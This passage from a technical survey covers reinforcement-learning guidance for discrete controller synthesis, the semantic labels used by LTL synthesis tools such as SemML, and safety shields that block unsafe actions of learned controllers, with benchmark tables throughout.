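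The features include the type of event, whether it is controllable, and whether the transition starts or ends in a marked state. Others record what the search has established about the target state and whether it has found a marked state, a winning state or a loop through a marked state. For example, after step 4 on the production line, the description of the return event includes "uncontrollable", "marked state found", "loop closed" and "no winning state yet". The same description can occur on a line with fifteen machines, and the network will give it the same value.

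Numerical features would transfer less well, because a larger instance may produce numbers that never occurred in training. The Q-values also have this problem, since a larger plant usually needs more expansions than the network predicted in training. But the search only needs the Q-values to be in the right order, as with DQN's inflated values.

The fixed list leaves out some information. In the Air Traffic problem, each plane has its own landing event, land.1, land.2 and so on. Giving each event its own input would make the number of inputs grow with the number of planes, so the program removes the index and keeps only "land". Two planes in quite different situations can then have identical descriptions, in which case the program expands the transition that entered the frontier first.

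Delgado (2023) calls the result a "very partially observable" decision process in *Aprendiendo políticas de exploración generales para escalar la síntesis de controladores discretos*, because the network has incomplete information about both the state and the actions. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply. The weights never diverged in the experiments, but on two problems the policy peaked during training and then got worse.

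The full procedure has three steps:

1. Train on a small instance for at least 500,000 expansions, saving the network every 5,000.
2. Take 100 of the saved networks, spread evenly over the training run, and test each on larger instances with a limit of 5,000 expansions. Keep the one that solves the most.
3. Use that network with the full time limit.

The second step is needed because a policy can do well on the training instance for reasons that don't apply to other instances. It may have learned good choices only along the path it usually takes, or it may rely on a peculiarity of the small plant. Networks from early in training may also be more varied, which improves the chance that one of them generalizes.

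### Results on six problems

The benchmark has six families of problems. The size of an instance depends on n, which determines the number of components, and k, which determines the number of states per component. Training used n = k = 2, where the whole plant has between 91 and 5,044 transitions. The test covered all sizes up to 15 × 15, or 225 instances per family, with ten minutes for each. The table gives the average number of instances solved.

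| Problem | Learned policy | Learned, without step 2 | Ready Abstraction | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Traffic | 99.2 | 79.0 | 88 | 82.6 |
| Bidding Workflow | 159.4 | 92.2 | 47 | 47.2 |
| Cat and Mouse | 22.8 | 23.6 | 24 | 22.0 |
| Dining Philosophers | 89.4 | 62.4 | 137 | 46.6 |
| Travel Agency | 99.2 | 100.6 | 65 | 51.8 |
| Transfer Line | 225 | 225 | 225 | 60.6 |
| Total | 695 | 583 | 586 | 311 |

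The learned policies clearly beat random exploration, so a network of 20 units can learn useful guidance from a plant with a few hundred or a few thousand transitions. They solved 109 more instances than Ready Abstraction overall, but 112 more on Bidding Workflow alone. Without Bidding Workflow, Ready Abstraction would be slightly ahead, with 539 against 536. Both methods solved every Transfer Line instance, so those results don't show which is better.

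Skipping step 2 saves time but loses the whole advantage in the totals. When Delgado and colleagues instead kept the network with the best result on the training instance, the total fell to 583, about the same as Ready Abstraction's.

Step 2 also uses the final test's grid of sizes. Training never includes these larger instances, but selection does, so 695 is probably too optimistic a forecast for sizes outside the grid. This matters less to someone who only needs controllers for instances on the grid, because an instance solved during selection stays solved. The ten-minute limit covers evaluating the network, but not training it or choosing among the saved versions.

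### Why the philosophers were harder

In the Dining Philosophers problem, philosophers sit around a table and share a fork with each neighbour. If each picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody can continue. Learned policies solved 89 instances on average, and Ready Abstraction solved 137.

Delgado and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the missing indices. They inspected the specifications and found that good exploration depends on which philosopher performs an event. A network that receives only "take a fork" can't distinguish an event by a waiting philosopher's neighbour from one by someone across the table. Cat and Mouse depends even more on the indices, and the learned policies barely outperformed random order there.

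*Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (Ubukata, Mu and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. All the philosophers behave alike, so a network gives many transitions similar scores. Ready Abstraction instead uses a fixed rule that expands uncontrollable events first, especially those with no known route to a goal, and this happens to expose the deadlocks in this problem quickly.

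The two explanations are compatible, though neither paper tests its own explanation directly. Turco's thesis restores some of the lost information by adding features built from the indices. These features are for GR(1) goals, which require certain conditions to recur forever as long as certain assumptions about the environment also recur. The drawback is that someone has to study each of the six problems and decide what information the network is missing, whereas Delgado and colleagues wanted features that a program can extract from any plant.

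### Adding the explored graph

A list of features for one transition describes little of the shape of the explored part. Ubukata and colleagues replace it with a graph neural network, which updates the numbers attached to each state using those of neighbouring states. The graph consists of the explored states and the frontier. After two rounds of updates, a small network scores each frontier transition from its two end states and its own features. To save time, the program keeps only the part of the graph within two transitions of the frontier. Learning was unstable with a limit of one transition, and a limit of three took longer without a noticeable gain.

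All methods had a limit of 5,000 expansions per instance, and both learned methods trained for only 100 episodes. Cat and Mouse is missing because the graph network ran out of memory on it.

| Problem | Ready Abstraction | Feature network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Traffic | 57 | 59.6 | 65.2 |
| Bidding Workflow | 38 | 38.2 | 45.6 |
| Dining Philosophers | 97 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Travel Agency | 45 | 52.4 | 60.0 |
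| Transfer Line | 195 | 45.4 | 221.0 |

The graph network did better than the feature network on every problem and better than Ready Abstraction on four of the five. It also learned faster, reducing total exploration during training by 18% (Air Traffic) to 86% (Transfer Line).

The result on the Transfer Line is mostly due to the short training. With full training and ten minutes per instance, the feature network of Delgado and colleagues solved all 225 instances. The tighter limit can explain only a small part of its fall to 45, since Ready Abstraction fell only from 225 to 195. Ubukata and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the small budget to test how quickly each method learns. The experiment is therefore evidence that the graph network learns faster, but it doesn't establish which network is better after long training.

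Counting expansions also favours the slower network, because it ignores the time needed to choose each one. A builder with a deadline needs to know how many minutes each network takes. On Dining Philosophers the graph made almost no difference, so information about the surrounding states does not seem to make up for whatever the network lacks there.

### Policies that work only near their training sizes

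A policy trained on one small instance may fail on sizes that seem only slightly different. Ubukata, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), using Air Traffic, where n is the number of planes and k the number of altitude levels. They trained 60 policies, ten on each of the six sizes with two or three planes and one to three levels. They ran the policies on a 15 × 15 grid of sizes with a limit of 10,000 expansions.

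Each policy succeeded mainly in a narrow diagonal band of sizes around its training size, and its performance dropped sharply outside that band. The paper calls this anisotropic generalization, meaning that a policy generalizes further in some directions than in others. Different policies often had bands in different places. Even policies trained on the same size with the same settings can differ markedly, because random choices early in training affect what they learn later.

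Part of the diagonal pattern may come from the problem itself. Delgado and colleagues report that no controller exists in Air Traffic when planes outnumber levels, so the diagonal of the grid separates the task of finding a controller from the task of proving that none exists. Nobody has yet mapped the other five problems in the same detail.

Since the policies succeed on different instances, Ubukata and colleagues combine them in a mixture of experts. They record how many expansions each policy needed on the instances it solved. For a new size, they estimate the number of expansions each policy will need as a weighted average of these records that gives nearby sizes the most weight. With a bandwidth of 1 in both directions, a solved instance one step away has weight 0.61, and an instance two steps away has weight 0.14. If the first took 400 expansions and the second took 1,000, the estimate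 is about 510.

This average leaves out failures. A policy that solved one easy neighbour in 100 expansions and failed on all the others would look better than one that solved every neighbour in 500 each. Anyone adopting the scheme could count each failure as using the full budget.

The program then adjusts the estimate for confidence. It turns the policy's values for the first frontier into probabilities and computes their entropy, which is high when the policy has no clear preference, and the margin between the two most probable transitions. With the estimate rescaled so that a higher number is better, the policy's score is

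score = rescaled estimate − entropy + margin

Higher scores give larger weights. The weights stay fixed during the search, and at each step the program expands the transition with the highest weighted average probability.

Every mixture solved more instances than any fixed policy. Most of the gain came with the second policy, and little came after the third. The program usually began with a policy trained on three planes and one or two levels, which solved the most instances, and then added one trained on three planes and three levels, which solved instances the first had missed. Each extra policy made every step slower, but total time grew more slowly than the number of policies because the search needed fewer expansions.

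The evidence is limited to one problem with two size parameters. Five parameters with 15 values each would give about 760,000 instances, and mapping where each policy works would take far too long.

### How a builder can detect the limit

A policy used outside its range usually runs out of time, but the builder can't tell from a timeout whether the plant is hard or the guidance is bad. The most direct test is to run several saved policies on a grid of moderately larger instances with a small budget, as in step 2 above, and plot the number of expansions. A sharp rise from one size to the next marks the end of a policy's range, provided that another policy or Ready Abstraction doesn't show the same rise there.

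Entropy and margin can warn of an unreliable policy before the search starts, and with less computation. If the first frontier has two transitions with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, the margin is 0.90 and the entropy is 0.20. With probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, the margin is 0.04 and the entropy is 0.69, close to the maximum for two options, so the policy barely distinguishes the two transitions. Low entropy and a large margin are not reliable evidence of a good policy, because a network can be confident and wrong. Values at the first step also give little information about frontiers that appear thousands of expansions later.

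It is safest to run a learned policy and Ready Abstraction side by side and accept whichever verdict comes first, since both methods give correct verdicts. This at most doubles the computation. In Delgado and colleagues' experiments, using the better method for each of the six problems would have solved about 744 instances, compared with 695 for the learned policies alone. Nearly all of the difference comes from Dining Philosophers.

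## Guiding temporal-logic synthesis by the meaning of each state

Delgado and colleagues' network takes only a few features of each transition as input. When the specification is an LTL formula, a program can guide its search with better information, because recent translations from LTL to automata label each state with the formulas that the system still has to satisfy. These labels often indicate which of two moves is better before the search has explored either.

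### From a formula to a parity game

Take the specification G F r → G F g: if requests keep coming forever, grants must keep coming forever. A program first translates the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, which gives every step a number called its priority. A run satisfies the formula if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is odd. (Some papers use even numbers or the smallest priority, which makes no real difference.) For this formula, an automaton with a single state is enough:

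| Signals in the step | Priority |
|---|---|
| A grant, with or without a request | 3 |
| A request but no grant | 2 |
| Neither | 1 |

If grants keep coming, the largest recurring priority is 3 and the formula holds. If grants stop but requests continue, it is 2 and the formula fails. If both stop, it is 1 and the formula holds, because its assumption is false.

The program then splits each step into two moves to obtain a parity game. The environment first decides whether to send a request, then the system decides whether to issue a grant. The game has three positions: the start of a round, "request sent" and "no request sent". The winner of a parity game never needs to remember how play reached a position, so a strategy is one choice per position.

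Strategy improvement solves such a game by repairing an arbitrary first strategy:

1. Find the opponent's best answer to the current strategy.
2. If the strategy wins against that answer, stop.
3. Otherwise, change the choice in positions where another move leads to a better result. If no change helps, the player has no winning strategy.

Suppose the system starts with "never grant". The environment's best response is to send a request in every round, which makes 2 the largest recurring priority. Granting after a request would give 3, so the system switches to granting. The largest recurring priority can now only be 3 or 1, so the system wins after one improvement. The algorithm finds the right answer from any starting strategy, but a good one saves work. Starting with "grant after every request" would have required no improvement.

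Nobody has established a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games that other researchers in the field have taken up. In 2017 Calude and colleagues found a quasipolynomial one, whose running time *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes as near polynomial. According to *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026), a game with n positions, m moves and 2k priorities takes time proportional to m times a factor of at most

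C(⌊log₂ n⌋ + k − 1, k − 1)

where C is the binomial coefficient. For a million positions and six priorities the factor is 210, and for 20 priorities it is about 6.9 million.

Results from October 2026 extend quasipolynomial time to harder games. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, prove this bound for simple stochastic games, which include chance moves. Known reductions extend it to mean-payoff games, where the players compete over a long-run average. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists AI-written papers with quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) presents an algorithm for parity games with a running time of order n²(n + m), which would be polynomial. But Soleymani and Farina still credit parity games only with quasipolynomial algorithms, so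 quasipolynomial time was the safe bound to rely on as of October 2026.

Even a polynomial algorithm would leave the main difficulty of synthesis in place, which is the size of the game.

### Formulas as labels

Safra's construction, the classical way to make an automaton deterministic, produces states whose meaning is very hard to recover. The newer translations follow the structure of the formula and label each state with a master formula, which is what remains of the whole specification, and monitors, which track goals that have to recur.

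A translator computes the next label by splitting a formula into a part about now and a part about later. For example, F a is equivalent to a ∨ X F a. If a is true now, the label becomes "true"; otherwise it stays F a.

Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025), in *SemML*, give the example ¬a ∨ G F(a ∧ X b). The system must either make a false in the first step or produce a followed by b infinitely often. If the system controls both signals and starts with a, the labels develop as follows:

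| Moment | Master formula | Monitored goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬a ∨ G F(a ∧ X b) | a ∧ X b |
| After a | G F(a ∧ X b) | b |
| After a, then b | G F(a ∧ X b) | true (one repetition completed) |

If the system instead sets *a* to false at the start, the master formula becomes "true" and the system has won. The bare graph lacks this information because it contains only two moves to two unexplored positions.

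### Trueness and its mistakes

In 2019, Křetínský and colleagues gave each label a score called trueness. To compute it, a program treats each outermost temporal operator as an ordinary variable and finds the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. The start label above has two variables, a and G F(a ∧ X b). Three of the four assignments satisfy it, all except "a true, G F(a ∧ X b) false", so its trueness is 3/4. After a, the label is the single variable G F(a ∧ X b), with trueness 1/2. After ¬a, the label is "true", with trueness 1. A system that maximizes trueness therefore picks ¬a, which satisfies the formula immediately.

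Trueness does not account for time, so the formula G a ∧ G ¬a has trueness 1/4 even though no sequence satisfies it. The translation often corrects such errors by unfolding the operators. Here, unfolding gives (a ∧ G a) ∧ (¬a ∧ G ¬a), which is false and has trueness 0.

Trueness also doesn't account for who controls each signal, and unfolding doesn't fix that. Consider (b ∧ X a) ∨ (¬b ∧ X(c ∧ d)), where the environment controls a and the system controls the rest. Choosing b leaves the label a, with trueness 1/2, while choosing ¬b leaves c ∧ d, with trueness 1/4. A system guided by trueness therefore chooses b and loses when the environment sets a to false. It could have guaranteed a win by choosing ¬b, because it controls both c and d.

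Trueness still provides a good first guess. On random parity formulas, a strategy that followed trueness and used the monitors to break ties won immediately in 56% of games, compared with 10% for a random strategy. Yet starting strategy improvement from trueness reduced the average number of steps only from 1,294 to 1,157. The implementation kept improving both players' choices across the whole game, including in regions that no longer affected the result.

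### Q-learning with three rewards

Křetínský and colleagues also applied tabular Q-learning to these games. The learner plays both sides, choosing the move with the largest Q-value for the system and the smallest for the environment. An episode stops when play returns to a position it has already visited, and the largest priority on that loop determines the winner. According to *Lasso Games* (2026), this finite game is equivalent to the infinite one. Using the largest priority from the whole episode instead would produce a different, easier game, solvable in polynomial time.

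The study compared three reward designs, each of which kept the rewards of the one before.

The simplest pays 1 for a winning loop and −1 for a losing one. All Q-values start at 0.

The next design adds a reward for the priority of each move, positive if the priority is odd and negative if it is even. The scale of these rewards makes one large priority outweigh all the smaller ones together. In a game with ten positions of priority 1, five of priority 2 and two of priority 3, the rewards are about 0.002, −0.039 and 0.392. Computing this scale requires a count of the positions in the whole game, so a program that builds only part of the game can't use it unchanged.

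The semantic design adds the labels. It initializes each Q-value to the trueness of the master formula after the move and rewards the learner when a monitor makes progress. For G F(a ∧ X b), playing a changes the monitored goal from a ∧ X b (trueness 1/4) to b (trueness 1/2), so the reward is the increase of 1/4.

The table gives the geometric mean number of steps, excluding runs that timed out. The competition formulas are about 200 problems from SYNTCOMP, the annual synthesis competition.

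| Formulas | Win/loss reward | With priorities | With labels | Strategy improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, safety or reachability | 2,177 | 1,993 | 103 | 1,094 |
| Random, parity | 2,869 | 2,141 | 174 | 1,294 |
| Competition, all | 3,142 | 2,664 | 1,004 | 631 |
| Competition, unrealizable | 1,141 | 1,223 | 101 | 951 |

The gain came from the labels rather than from Q-learning itself. On random parity formulas, Q-learning with the win/loss reward needed more than twice as many steps as strategy improvement. Adding priorities helped a little, and adding the labels then cut the number of steps from 2,141 to 174. The semantic design changes both the starting values and the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

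The comparison with strategy improvement also somewhat favors Q-learning. Q-learning stopped as soon as its strategy won from the starting position, while strategy improvement had to solve the whole game. The step counts don't measure time for either method. For Q-learning, each visit to a position is one step, and the repeated checks of whether the strategy already wins are not counted. For strategy improvement, the count is the number of iterations times the size of the game.

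On the competition formulas, strategy improvement needed fewer steps than semantic Q-learning and timed out less often (4% of runs against 9%). In one class of formulas with intricate temporal patterns, Q-learning did slightly worse with the labels, taking 3,944 steps compared with 3,490 for priorities alone. Semantic Q-learning did best on unrealizable formulas. Křetínský and colleagues suspect this is because people usually write such benchmarks by adding a small fault to a realizable formula, and the labels make that fault easy to find.

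### Learning from games already solved

Q-learning starts from scratch on every new game, as DQS does on every new formula. But the labels are formulas in every game, so a model can learn from solved games how to judge labels in new ones. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Guessing Winning Policies in LTL Synthesis by Semantic Learning*, computed over 200 features of the labels and trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to decide which of two moves is more promising. The strategy guessed this way was often winning, even for complex formulas, before any solver had analysed the game.

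Training requires examples of good moves, which are hard to define. Suppose two positions each have a move to the goal and a move to the other position. Moving to the other position is fine if the system then goes to the goal, but if it makes this detour from both positions, it goes back and forth forever. A solver may label one detour as winning and the other as losing, although they are equally good. A model trained on these labels would learn the solver's arbitrary choice.

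The researchers therefore scored each move by searching the game tree that follows it. In the version used for SemML, a move that wins immediately scores 1, a move that wins only after many more moves scores slightly above 0, and a move that loses quickly scores close to −1.

### How SemML alternates exploration and solving

The 2023 features took too long to compute for a competitive tool, which needs hundreds of recommendations per second. SemML uses a faster model and builds the game around its advice. From the system's side, it works as follows:

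1. Take a state from the queue and compute its possible moves. Follow every move of the environment, but only the system's most promising reply to each, and add the new states to the queue.
2. Continue until the explored part is closed, meaning that every environment position has all its successors and every system position has at least one.
3. Solve this part exactly, treating unexplored states as losses for the system. If the system wins, the formula is realizable.
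4. Otherwise, choose some system positions with untried moves, preferring those with high trueness. Add the next-best move in each and return to step 1.

SemML also runs the same procedure from the environment's side to look for a proof of unrealizability, and it switches between the two searches. For the formula ¬a ∨ G F(a ∧ X b), good advice leads the search directly to the state labelled "true", so the solver proves the win without building the part of the game in which a and b must recur.

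As in the on-the-fly search of a plant, bad advice costs time but can't make the verdict wrong.

The model is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. SemML has four of these models for different kinds of states. Each has 15 trees of depth 2 and uses 3 to 10 features. One common feature is a variant of trueness that counts an assignment only if the formula holds whatever the opponent does with its own signals. For the label a in the misleading example, this variant gives 0.

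Křetínský and colleagues also tried neural networks, support vector machines and larger tree models. The larger ones were more accurate, but they were so slow that the tool solved fewer problems. A large network is practical in AlphaZero because each evaluation replaces a great deal of search. SemML can compute another part of the game so quickly that a slow evaluation isn't worth the time.

For training, they combined common specification patterns into 1,000 random formulas whose automata had at most 500 states. They used no competition problems, so that SYNTCOMP would remain a fair test.

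### What learning added in 2025

The main competitor was Strix, which had won the LTL tracks of SYNTCOMP every year from its publication in 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023. Strix also explores the game piece by piece, guided by a handwritten score based on trueness. Křetínský and colleagues ran SemML with its learned models and again with Strix's score in their place, allowing 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of realizability problems solved.

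| Problems | Strix | SemML with Strix's score | SemML with learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTCOMP 2024 (1,111) | 978 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Large synthetic formulas (200) | 30 | 67 | 83 |

Engineering accounts for 21 of the 22 additional solutions on the competition problems. One change merged system states that have the same moves and priorities. In one problem, the game had over 19 million states in Strix and about 60,000 in SemML. The learned models solved ten problems that the handwritten score missed, but missed nine that it solved. On problems where at least one version took more than 30 seconds, the two were about equally fast on average.

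On the synthetic formulas, which resemble the training data, learning added 16 solutions to the 37 gained through engineering and made the tool about 1.4 times faster on the problems that both versions solved.

The learned advice was better on synthetic test games. On a scale where 1 means always recommending the best move, random choice got about 0.5, Strix's score got 0.59 to 0.75 depending on the kind of state, and the boosted trees got 0.75 to 0.93. Two plausible reasons this didn't help more in the competition are that many realizable problems there are arbiters, for which a solver has to explore nearly the whole game whatever order it uses, and that the competition formulas differ from the training formulas. Training on competition problems as well might help a builder whose specifications resemble them, but nobody has reported that experiment.

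This comparison measures learned guidance against handwritten guidance that already uses the labels. It doesn't measure the benefit of using guidance over using none, which could be much larger.

The 2025 paper also compares SemML with NeuroSynt, whose network proposes a complete circuit for a checker to test. Alone, the network solved 349 of the 1,111 problems, including eight that SemML could not solve. Together with Strix, it solved 1,001, one more than SemML. Seven of the eight came from one family of faulty arbiters, where the network had probably learned a pattern that works at any size.

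### SemML 2.0 and the 2025 benchmarks

*SemML 2.0* makes the advice more precise and reduces the computation it requires. Before scoring a state, the tool removes the parts of the label that the opponent controls, assuming the worst outcome for them. When there are many moves, it gives each one a single score and compares only the best eight in pairs. With 256 moves, this takes 28 pairwise comparisons instead of 32,640. Another model predicts which player's side the search should explore first.

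Křetínský and colleagues tested it on all 1,585 benchmarks of SYNTCOMP 2025, again with 30 minutes for each. They compared it with Strix and with ltlsynt, which builds the whole automaton and won the competition's LTL tracks that year. The last two columns count the problems for which a tool also produced a strategy, either as a Mealy machine (a finite-state machine whose outputs depend on its state and current inputs) or as a circuit.

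| Tool | Realizability verdicts | Mealy machines | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| First SemML | 1,361 | – | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

The lead of 66 verdicts over Strix is larger than it looks. Every tool solved the same 924 problems within ten seconds and none solved another 128, which leaves only 533 on which they could differ.

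It is unclear how much of this lead is due to learning. Křetínský and colleagues attribute the 51 additional verdicts over the first SemML to both better guidance and better engineering, and they report no run with the learned models switched off. One purely technical change, a new ordering of the variables in the data structure that stores formulas, was a key factor in solving an entire family of benchmarks. For circuits, most of the gain of 102 comes from a new procedure for extracting and shrinking controllers, which involves no learning. The 2025 experiment therefore remains the best evidence on the learned models, and it showed almost no net benefit from them on competition problems.

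SemML 2.0 also failed to settle 43 problems that ltlsynt settled. Some were arbiters for which exploring only part of the game saves nothing. Others had an obvious solution, such as copying each input to a matching output, which ltlsynt recognizes from the formula before it builds an automaton. Running both tools would have settled 1,455 problems. ltlsynt is also much faster on easy problems, partly because SemML has to load its models first.

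A builder can run a synthesized circuit and check it with an independent model checker, which would catch an error in the translation or the solver. Neither is possible with only a verdict on whether the specification is realizable. SemML 2.0's developers wrote their own model checker to validate the tool's output.

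## Blocking unsafe actions of a learned controller

In SemML and in the on-the-fly search of a plant, a learned model helps an exact algorithm find a controller but never acts on the plant itself. Sometimes the controller itself has to learn, because nobody can specify good performance in advance. For example, an engineer can specify that a car must not run a red light, but the controller has to learn from experience how a particular passenger likes to be driven.

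In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) first synthesize a strategy that permits many actions, all compatible with the specification, and then use reinforcement learning to choose among them.

### Permissive strategies

In each position, a permissive strategy gives a set of actions instead of the single action an ordinary winning strategy gives, and the controller wins whichever one it picks. A permissive strategy must also include every winning strategy that works without memory. If it also includes every winning strategy that uses memory, it is maximally permissive.

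For a safety specification, a maximally permissive strategy always exists. It allows every action that, whatever the environment does, keeps play inside the winning region (the positions from which the system can still win). In the icy roof example, it allows only leaving when at the site and only staying when in the shelter. A learner would have no choice to make there, but most plants leave it more choice.

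Wen and colleagues tested the idea on two robots that take turns moving on a square grid and must never collide. The learner had to discover that it earned a reward whenever the robots were diagonal to each other. It used a version of Q-learning that assumes the other robot makes the worst possible moves. On a 4 × 4 grid with a discount factor of 0.9, the learned values converged to 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, the best possible values when a diagonal position is zero, one, two or three moves away. On a 10 × 10 grid, with 9,900 pairs of positions, computing the strategy took 300 seconds and learning took 772.

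### Building a shield

Solving a game over the whole plant is often impossible, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) models only what matters for safety. The builder supplies a safety specification and an abstraction, which is a small finite model that allows everything the real plant can do and possibly more. The abstraction needs no rewards or probabilities, and the learner can be a neural network.

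Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, so a learner has to find out which levels are cheap. The program builds the shield as follows:

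1. Translate the specification into an automaton. Here it records the valve's setting and the time since the last switch.
2. Write the abstraction as another automaton, which tracks the water level.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the valve's setting. This game has 602 states.
4. Compute the winning region backwards from failure.
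5. In each state, allow only the actions that lead back into the winning region whatever the environment does.

A position can be losing before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the valve closed one second ago and 2 litres remain. It must stay closed for two more seconds, and users may draw the last 2 litres in that time. Counting in whole litres, the shield's rules for a valve that is free to switch are:

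| Valve now | May open or stay open | May close or stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | At 93 litres or less | At 2 litres or more |
| Open | At 97 litres or less | At 4 litres or more |

Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add up to 6 litres and raise the tank from 93 litres to 99. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres. The learner decides what to do between these limits.

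Every run under this shield satisfies the specification as long as the plant behaves as the abstraction allows. The shield also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some behaviour the abstraction allows could then cause a violation, whatever the controller did afterwards.

### Filtering choices or correcting them

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-shield also works with a network that has finished training.

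For Q-learning, an environment with a pre-shield is a Markov decision process with some actions removed, so the usual convergence theorem still applies. The learner must observe the shield's state as well as the plant's, unless the plant's state already determines it. In the tank example, the learner must observe the time since the last switch.

The maximum in the learning target should cover only the allowed actions. Suppose rewards are minus the energy used and all table entries start at 0. The learner never tries a blocked action, so that action's entry stays at 0, while the entries for allowed actions become negative as they are learned. Including the blocked action in the maximum would therefore make the target permanently too high.

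With a post-shield, the action that the plant carried out gets the normal update. The builder has to decide what to do with the action that the learner proposed. Suppose the tank is at 95 litres with the valve closed, and the entries are −2 for opening and −6 for staying closed. The learner proposes opening, and the shield keeps the valve closed. The step costs 1 unit of energy, the best allowed next value is −7, and γ = 0.9, so the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−7) = −7.3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for staying closed becomes −6.65. The entry for opening depends on the rule:

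| Update for the blocked action | New entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | The learner keeps proposing it |
| Same reward as the replacement | −4.65 | Its value approaches that of staying closed |
| A penalty of 20 instead of the reward | −14.15 | The learner soon prefers staying closed |

Alshiekh and colleagues propose the last two rules. Giving the same reward makes "open" equivalent to "stay closed" in this state, which is harmless while the shield is on. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but changes the objective. In one of their grid worlds, learners with penalties settled on a suboptimal path. The only learner to find the best path received no penalties and submitted its top three actions in order, so that the shield could take the first safe one. Convergence also requires the shield's rule for choosing replacements to stay fixed during training.

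According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), shields that simply reject unsafe actions lose their convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning. The paper proposes a shield that uses noisy sensor readings to turn the policy into a safer one. This calculation is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it during training.

Training a controller under the shield, when possible, usually gives better performance than adding the shield afterward. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on a car that must follow another as closely as possible without crashing. A controller trained with a pre-shield had a cost of 6,912, while one shielded only after training had a cost of 11,371. Choosing the replacement actions to minimize cost reduced the second figure only to 10,768. A policy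 trained without a shield may depend on actions that the shield later blocks, and replacing those actions one at a time doesn't fix the strategy they were part of.

In both arrangements, the learner comes to depend on its shield. With a pre-shield, it never learns what the blocked actions do. Under the same-reward rule, it learns that opening the valve at 95 litres is as good as keeping it closed. Even with penalties, unsafe actions can remain in the final policy. The remedy is to keep the shield on permanently and treat the network and the shield as one controller. A low number of interventions in testing is weak evidence that the shield can be removed, because the tests may miss rare states where it is needed.

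### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on five tasks.

| Task | Learner | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with bombs | Q-table | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-table | 0.6 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | DQN | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
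| Seaquest | DQN | – | No violations, same performance |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | Under 1 s | Optimal policy reached sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

These tasks were fairly easy to shield, partly because the models of the grid worlds were exact. In Seaquest, the network received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real vehicle would need sensors to measure such quantities, and the proof doesn't cover sensor errors. The Seaquest specification also covered only when to surface, so the shield didn't protect the submarine from enemies.

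### When a shield blocks nearly everything

Some shields block any action that could ever lead to a violation, however unlikely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) simulates a slippery corridor with a pit, where such a shield allowed only 2% of a greedy controller's actions. A more precise abstraction helps the shield allow more actions if the blocked ones are harmless, but if they are risky, the builder has to accept some of that risk.

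Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare the risks of the available actions. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. A δ-shield allows action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

With δ = 0.5, the rule allows any action up to twice as risky as the safest one. It always leaves at least one action available, whereas a fixed limit on risk could block every action in a dangerous state.

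They tested the shield on Pac-Man, using a model of the ghosts' behavior learned from observation. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned model accumulate. The table covers 300 training games for each maze.

| Maze and ghosts | Average score without shield | With shield | Games won without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
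| 17 × 6, two | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead often gave too little warning to avoid getting surrounded. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

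If the learner stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ slightly and restore it once progress resumes. However, a δ-shield doesn't limit the total risk, because it checks each action separately. Suppose a delivery ends with a step that fails with probability 0.1. Two stages precede it, each with a safe detour and a shortcut that also fails with probability 0.1. At either stage, the shortcut has a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and the detour has a risk of 0.1, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both shortcuts. A controller that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With 20 such stages, a controller that takes every shortcut would fail with probability 0.89.

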